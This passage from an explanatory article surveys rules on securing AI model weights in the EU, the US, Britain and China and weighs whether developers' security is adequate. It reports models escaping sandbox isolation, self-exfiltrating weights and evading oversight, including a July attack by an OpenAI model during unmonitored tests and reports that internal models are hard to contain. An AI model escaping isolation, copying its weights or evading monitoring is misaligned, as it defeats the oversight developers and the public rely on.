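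The Code treats self-exfiltration as an insider threat, so a company's protection against insiders has to cover theft and sabotage by its own models, for example by running them in sandboxes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to show how it meets the Code, which is why it lists sandboxes alongside staff screening. If a person or a model takes weights out of a company without permission and the breach is serious, the company should report it to the EU's AI Office within five days.

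This duty goes further than any other jurisdiction's rules on rogue agents, but it has two large gaps. First, a company can meet the minimum without trying to stop the most capable states. Second, the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and it exempts research and testing before then. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack, so it is unclear how far the duty applied to that model.

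**The United States.** California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, and how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight. Developers choose their own security standard, but they must follow the one they publish or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. They can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

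California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency quietly copied a model, the developer might have no duty under that law to tell anyone.

The federal government has twice introduced rules on model weights and then withdrawn them. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected the weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced closed weights, which it abandoned in May. Federal law punishes people who steal from AI companies, such as Linwei Ding, but it does not require the companies to make theft difficult.

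**Britain.** No British law deals specifically with protecting AI models. General network security rules cover some cloud services, and a bill introduced in November 2025 proposed extending them to larger data centres. In a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity from January 2025, the government asks developers to protect their models and infrastructure. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on principles before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

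**China.** Chinese law requires companies that run networks to grade their systems by importance, protect them accordingly and report serious incidents within hours. These duties apply to AI developers but are not specific to model weights. A national AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses the loss of control over AI, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

### Is present security enough?

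Anthropic has said that no frontier developer can currently stop the most capable attackers, and OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The dispute is about whether the two companies should keep building and using stronger models in the meantime.

The companies mainly argue that several imperfect defences can work well together, because one may stop or reveal an attack that gets past another. The September incident supports this, because OpenAI's isolation failed but its monitoring worked, and nobody has reported serious damage. OpenAI has also shown that it will accept delays to its most important work, which many critics would have doubted before August.

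The argument is weaker if the defences tend to fail together. In July the isolation failed during tests that OpenAI was not monitoring, and both the weak isolation and the lack of monitoring came from underestimating the model. A company that misjudges its next model could easily repeat this, since it decides how much protection to apply based on what it thinks the model can do.

OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that regulators expect for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. But OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

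In October OpenAI also called for binding rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, and the companies that host and deploy their models, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want such a rule, which would raise costs for competitors that spend less on security. The proposal may still be sound, since a rule for everyone would ease the competitive pressure that Sella Nevo describes.

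On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

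It is hard to know how widespread these views are, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the worried employees have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't, so their doubts deserve more weight than most outside criticism.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

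Anthropic is right about internal models. If a model is too hard to control to be released, its developer still needs a good reason to believe that it can use the model safely. The developer's own agents would still run on the model, with access to code and computing clusters, and the model's weights would be more tempting to steal.
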